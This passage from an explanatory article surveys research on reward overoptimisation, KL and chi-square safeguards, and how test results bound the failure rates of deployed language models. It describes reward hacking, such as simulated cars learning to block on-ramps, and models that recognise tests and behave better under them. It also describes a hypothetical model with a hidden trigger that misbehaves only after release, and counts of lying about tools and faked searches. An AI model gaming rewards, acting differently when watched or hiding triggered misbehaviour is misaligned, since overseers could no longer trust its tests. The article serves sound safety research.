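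The theorem does not explain the peak either, since it would allow the gold score to keep rising. Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise with half the gold score's variance, then the gold score rises on average by two thirds of any increase in the proxy, however large. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

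One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that P follows Q. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaked with a single reward model, two rounds would make the gain 69% larger. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances d add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

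### Later measurements

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4, a large language model, preferred the trained model's responses to reference answers. The curve had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers does not fully explain it.

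Neither study gave a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. After M comparisons, no method can improve the average reward by more than

σ√(2 min(D, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where D is the divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The first part is the sub-Gaussian bound. For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the developers know nothing about any others, and the expected maximum of N normal rewards is at most σ√(2 ln N). The ceiling therefore rises very slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 24%. A divergence much above ln(pM) brings no further guaranteed benefit.

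Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. It explained about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped at random, with close calls flipped most often to make the noise realistic.

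The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are weaker evidence for √(ln M), because ln M fits almost as well over this range, and for the smallest proxy the tests could not separate the two. The simplified model also treats rewards as independent, so comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared, whereas the real reward models had to generalise to new prompts. The theory can explain why the gain stops growing but not why it reverses. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, so its average is right for any Q and the true reward never falls.

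### Whether a KL limit is a safeguard

Developers often limit the divergence, hoping to keep the language model where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail completely. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. If the error gives the proxy a heavy upper tail, the construction from the payments example applies. For any target score and any positive limit on the divergence, some language model within that limit has an average proxy score above the target.

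If the true reward has light tails, its average hardly changes at such a small divergence. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.01 nats can change the average by at most 0.14. The developers could see an enormous score while users got almost the same responses as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

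In this theorem, the catastrophe is only a failure to improve. But if the true reward itself has a heavy lower tail, so that very rare responses do extreme harm, the same construction makes the expected harm arbitrarily large even when the divergence is small.

Light tails give a much better result when the error is also independent of the true reward. The factor exp(proxy/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty, then splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so penalised training changes the true reward just as training on it directly with the same β would. As developers relax the penalty, the true reward rises without limit if it has no maximum. If the true reward and the error are normal with equal variances, the gain is always 71% of the ceiling √(2σ²D).

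Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two public reward models to see which case applies. For the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, they generated 16,000 responses with a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The result for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. A sample this size gives little information about responses rarer than one in 10,000, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. This is decent evidence that these reward models are safe from the construction, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

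If the tails are light, why did the gold score fall in the experiments of Gao and colleagues? Kwa and colleagues think that the error was not independent of the true reward, because the features that cause the largest overestimates also make responses worse. They give an example of how dependence can spoil the result even with light tails. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push the true reward above a fixed level. (The paper gives this level as 0. It should be 1, because a very high total still favours the top of the range.)

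The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad language models exist within a small divergence, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence would more likely both grow. They worry more about a fixed limit on the divergence, because once the proxy score is very high, making the worst overestimates more extreme raises it more than making ordinary responses good. Capping the score prevents this but can create another problem. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

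### Limits on the density ratio

The chi-square divergence gives a guarantee without independence or light tails. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have finite variances and a positive correlation r under P. Measuring both in standard deviations from their averages under P, we can write

proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (remainder)

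where the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for chi-square, the average of the remainder under Q is at most √χ²(Q‖P). Rearranging gives their theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²(Q‖P)))/r

For best-of-n, Mroueh calculates that the chi-square divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 7.26 for n = 16. If scores are normal and the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, best-of-16 must therefore raise the true reward by at least 0.66 standard deviations. If the error were independent normal noise, the actual gain would be 1.59. At n = 64 the guaranteed gain is below zero, because the square root of the chi-square divergence grows much faster than the proxy score.

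Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a robot that waters tomatoes, and also on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

For tasks with many steps, the paper distinguishes two ways of measuring a shift. One compares the actions chosen in each situation. The other compares how often each situation and action occurs over time, which also captures small changes in action that lead to very different situations. For a chatbot answering one prompt at a time, the two are equivalent. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, where higher is better:

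| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | Chi-square, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

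Any of these penalties is far better than none. What the penalty compares often matters more than which divergence it uses, most clearly for insulin. For the language model, chi-square's advantage over KL is 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. In the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better than chi-square when the penalty compared situations alone. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which requires the true reward to find.

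A chi-square limit severely restricts what the new policy can do. Suppose the original language model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the developers want it to succeed every time. The KL divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, but the chi-square divergence is about a million, and the theorem then subtracts up to a thousand standard deviations from the proxy gain. A chi-square limit is therefore practical mainly when the original model already behaves well fairly often and training only has to make good behaviour more common.

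Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues list them as an alternative. A quantilizer limits the density ratio itself by drawing at random from the top fraction q of the original model's responses, as ranked by the proxy. Those responses become 1/q times as likely and the rest are never drawn, so the KL divergence from the original model is −ln q. For any nonnegative loss, the expected loss is at most 1/q times the original model's, even if the proxy is completely wrong and the loss has a heavy tail.

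With q = 1/16 and normal scores, the quantilizer raises the average score by 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. No method with the same cap on the density ratio can raise the average more. If one original response in a million is disastrous, both methods produce at most 16 disastrous responses per million on average. A KL limit of 1.84 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, would by itself allow almost 17% of responses to be disastrous.

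The cap protects users only if the original model rarely gives harmful responses. If 5% of its responses are harmful, a factor of 16 allows that share to rise to 80%. The cap applies equally to good responses, so one that occurs once in a million draws can occur at most 16 times in a million afterwards.

### Bounds for the whole training process

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, also account for errors from finite data. They compare the measured objective, which is the average proxy score minus an estimated KL penalty, with its value under the true reward and the exact penalty. The difference is at most the sum of a sampling error, a reward-shift error and a clipping error.

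Reward shift is the part due to the reward model. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

√(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) × (root-mean-square error of the reward model under P)

The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound allows an average error of up to 0.29 under best-of-16 sampling. This limit reaches 1 at about n = 200, where the bound becomes vacuous. When both the prompts and the responses change, the first factor is at most the product of a factor for the prompts and a factor for the responses, so two moderate shifts can combine into a large one.

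The sampling error depends on how many prompts the developers use and how many responses they generate for each. More responses per prompt reduce only part of this error, and reducing the rest requires more prompts. The clipping error arises because developers often cap the logarithm of the density ratio to keep rare responses from dominating the estimated penalty. A low cap makes the estimate less noisy, but more data will not remove the error it causes.

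In 2026, Li and colleagues also published generalisation bounds for RLHF, but they assumed a linear reward model and an exact KL penalty. Tang and colleagues' bound covers more realistic reward models, but using it requires knowing the reward model's error against the true reward. Researchers can calculate that error when a gold reward model supplies the true reward. Developers who rely on human comparisons have to estimate it, because comparisons between pairs of responses do not directly reveal it.

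## Deployed AI systems: what test results imply about failure in use

Developers can calculate how far training has shifted a language model's responses. After release, users decide what to ask, and nobody has a formula for how their conversations differ from the developers' tests. Let P be the distribution of test conversations and Q the distribution of conversations in use. The most important failures are rare and serious, such as helping someone build a weapon, and developers may see none of them in testing.

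If a model fails none of 300,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate under P is below about 1 in 100,000. A model with failure rate p would pass every test with probability (1 − p)^300,000, which is 5% when p is 0.00001. This limit assumes that the tests are independent and that the developers recognise every failure. If the tests are ten versions each of 30,000 scenarios, the limit could be as weak as 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent but the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 1 in 50,000.

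The interval for bounded losses converts this limit into one for use:

| D(Q‖P) in nats | Highest failure rate in use | Multiple of the test rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.038% | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.23% | 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.87% | 870 |
| 1 | 12% | 12,000 |
| 4.05 | 41% | 41,000 |

At 1 nat, the model could fail in up to about 12% of real conversations. This is an upper limit, not a forecast. The failure rate would reach it only if the shift favoured exactly the conversations in which the model fails, and most changes in how people use a model aren't linked to its failures in this way. If users never had the kinds of conversation that make up 63% of the tests, and nothing else changed, the divergence would also be 1 nat, but failures could become at most 2.7 times as common. A shift could come closer to the worst case if users searched for prompts that make the model fail, or if the model behaved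 better whenever it recognised a test.

More testing hardly lowers the upper limit on the failure rate in use. When D(Q‖P) is 1 nat, ten times as many tests with still no failures lower the limit from 12% to 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 2 × 10⁴⁶ tests. The limit also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. If D(P‖Q) is 1 nat and D(Q‖P) is unknown, the limit is 63%.

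### Telling tests from real use

Nobody knows D(Q‖P) for a deployed model, but a detector can give a minimum for it, as one did for the X-rays from two hospitals. If it recognises a share a of real conversations and mistakes a share b of tests for real ones, then

D(Q‖P) ≥ d(a‖b)

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tried this with GPT-5.2, a language model made by their employer, OpenAI. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in every conversation, and separate calls to the same model judged whether each conversation was a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.89% to 100% of the conversations in each group of tests. The lowest of these figures was for a private set of questions called OpenAI-Proof QA. For that set, a is 0.9462 and b is 0.0111, so

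D(Q‖P) ≥ 0.9462 × ln(0.9462/0.0111) + 0.0538 × ln(0.0538/0.9889) ≈ 4.21 − 0.16 = 4.05 nats

Only 360 conversations came from this set, so b could be as high as 2.5%, which would lower the minimum to about 3.3 nats. For tests of scheming, in which a model might covertly work against its instructions, the detector missed only about one in 10,000, so the minimum is 8.5 nats.

A lower bound on the divergence between test and use weakens the guarantee that test results provide, but it does not show that failures occur. At 4.05 nats, a test failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is compatible with a failure rate of 41% in use, and the true divergence may be larger. But the detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. Like the laterality labels on X-rays, these cues increase the divergence whether or not they affect the error.

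The detector's error rates can also support a much tighter limit under a stronger assumption, that the model's chance of failing depends only on whether it takes a conversation for a test. The model judges 94.62% of real conversations and 1.11% of the OpenAI-Proof QA conversations to be real, a ratio of 85. If it failed in at most 1 in 100,000 of these tests, it could fail in at most 85 in 100,000 real conversations, because a higher rate would have shown up in the tests it mistook for real use. For the scheming tests, the ratio is about 9,500, so the same failure rate in tests gives a limit of 9.5%. The assumption may be false, because a model's answer to a direct question may not match whatever governs its behaviour.

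Other studies give the AUC instead of a pair of error rates. In Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, 12 language models judged 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In a pair with one transcript of each kind, a model with an AUC of 0.89 scores the first one higher 89% of the time if it is the test, but only 11% of the time if it is the real one. The data-processing inequality, applied to such pairs, gives

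D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P) ≥ d(0.89‖0.11) ≈ 1.63 nats

This is a minimum for the sum of the two divergences, so it does not show how large either is alone.

Part of this difference may come from which model wrote the transcripts rather than from testing. Among real transcripts, the choice of model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing the last few messages with new ones did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for developers who have none. Their real transcripts also come from public sources, so they may not resemble any company's own traffic.

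Models that can recognise a test often do not mention it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of the scheming tests as tests, but its written reasoning showed this awareness in only 26.8% of them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations, yet more than 93.9% of the responses showed no awareness of being tested. A model's not mentioning a test is therefore poor evidence that the divergence between test and deployment is small.

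### Estimating failures nobody has seen

If a failure is too rare to appear in any test, developers might still estimate its probability from the network's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes this approach. For example, suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure with any practical amount of sampling.

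One version of the method approximates the activations in a network's first layer with a normal distribution. It calculates the mean and covariance this would produce in the next layer, fits another normal distribution to them, and repeats the process through to the output. The researchers consider this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each quantity. Suppose two layers calculate the same complicated yes-or-no function and the output checks whether their answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

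They also explain why a small KL divergence between the approximation and the real activations is not enough. A feature that represents lethality might be almost useless for predicting typical activations but essential for estimating the chance of catastrophe. Since KL is an average, an approximation chosen to minimise it may leave that feature out. When they published the proposal, their methods had not outperformed importance sampling. Two members of the group, Wu and Hilton, continued the work in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025).

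Such estimates could help expose a model that behaves well only when it classifies its input as a test. If it sometimes misclassified a test as real use, its probability of catastrophe under P would be slightly higher than a harmless model's, even if no test revealed a failure. But an accurate estimate under P may be a poor guide to failure in use, as an appendix on distributional shift acknowledges. Developers could widen P by adding noise to the inputs, or estimate the failure rate over all the inputs a team of testers might generate. The Alignment Research Center describes a model that neither method would detect, because it misbehaves only on a particular input that it predicts will appear after release, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

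This kind of trigger shows how little divergence a serious failure may need. Suppose the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, which appears in 1% of real conversations, while each test contains a random 128-bit number. The chance of finding the trigger in a test is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the rest of each conversation has the same distribution in testing and use, the divergence is

d(0.01‖2⁻¹²⁸) ≈ 0.83 nats

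The model fails in 1% of real conversations, and no feasible number of random tests would reveal these failures. The researchers hope to estimate the failure rate better by using all the information the model contains about its future inputs, but they have not shown how to do this in general.

### Acting cautiously on unfamiliar inputs

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable and that AI systems should detect it and then ask for help or do something safe. In his example, which is an instance of the two-world argument, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty work surface finds a vase in the way, and nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

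Test results would be much more informative if a system reliably stopped on inputs that were underrepresented in tests. If it stopped on every input more than 100 times as common in use as in tests, its failure rate in use could be at most 100 times its test rate. A test rate of 1 in 100,000 would then guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in use, however large the KL divergence. This guarantee holds only if stopping is itself safe and the system detects every such input.

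Experiments suggest that unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level collected it about 95% of the time. When Plaut's collaborators put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. They let agents hand control to an expert, but several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. A simple rule based on the agent's confidence did better. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also did better, because an agent that has not finished after a long time has probably missed the coin. This fixed-probability rule would be less useful if reaching the wrong goal caused immediate harm.

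Results for language models were more encouraging. On 144 simulated tasks involving tools, precise instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score of 12 models by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But the experiment did not include a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

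Plaut excludes failures that were already present in testing but too rare for anyone to notice, which can occur without any distribution shift. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations, both in testing and in use, will fail about 100 times in ten million conversations.

### Fixed responses and the model's own

Some tests check how a model ranks existing responses to each prompt instead of having it write its own. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that such a test cannot show how often the model would ask for clarification, refuse or give a tentative answer. These choices matter most when two principles conflict, such as when a helpful answer might also be harmful.

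He compares the average loss on a fixed collection of responses (Q) with the average loss on the model's own responses in deployment (P). For a loss between 0 and L, he bounds the difference by 2LV, where V is the total variation distance between P and Q. LV is enough for such a loss. The bound 2LV is exact for losses that can range from −L to L.

Since the prompts are the same, all of the divergence comes from the responses. For 200-token responses with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees only that V is at most 0.93. Razeghi offers no experiments, so the size of the gap in practice remains open. When the model under test writes its own responses under the same conditions as in use, the chain rule shows that the responses add nothing to the divergence, so all of it comes from the prompts.

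### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can reduce both parts of the divergence by testing a new model on real conversations with an older one. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Use an automated grader to count each kind of misbehaviour.
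4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to study three releases: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts after its release but before looking at the results, although they later corrected two errors in the comparisons. These are some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses:

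| Behaviour | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use | GPT-5.2, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Most forecasts across the three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2, but they were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

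The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Large errors remained even when the researchers tested GPT-5.4 in the simulation with prompts from its own users. Without those differences in the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

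In KL terms, this failure of the simulation was tiny. A change from 1.7 to 35.2 cases per 100,000 requires a divergence of only

d(0.000352‖0.000017) ≈ 0.0007 nats

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, which implies a divergence of at least about 0.00007 nats between the two distributions. The similar rates suggest that the model rarely recognizes the simulated conversations as tests, but they don't rule out large changes in the rate of rare failures, which a detector of tests could easily miss.

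Deliberately difficult prompts were less useful for forecasting, though they are still needed to study how a model behaves under stress. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content across the three releases, while the difficult prompts predicted seven. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the difficult prompts for that category but in only 0.11% of responses in use, so the failure rate fell about 60-fold from testing to use. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, its failure rate was 0.0% on the difficult prompts but 11.4 cases per 100,000 in use. A small test set could easily produce no failures at that rate, since ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 26,000 failure-free tests, even if the test prompts had the same distribution as those in use.

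Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. Across the five models tested, 95% of estimates were within a factor of 11. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains few agentic tasks.

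These results are good evidence that ordinary shifts can be far less harmful than the KL worst case, at least for fairly common failures in chat. But OpenAI conducted both studies on its own models, and the main study excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The same automated grader counted failures before and after release, so a failure it could not recognise would be missing from both counts and the forecast would look accurate.

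Simulations can still miss very rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure with a rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. For GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. If a simulation of that size found no failures, it could only put the rate below about 1 in 18,000. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. Their sample of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 would have had about a 7% chance, so the check after release would probably have missed it too.
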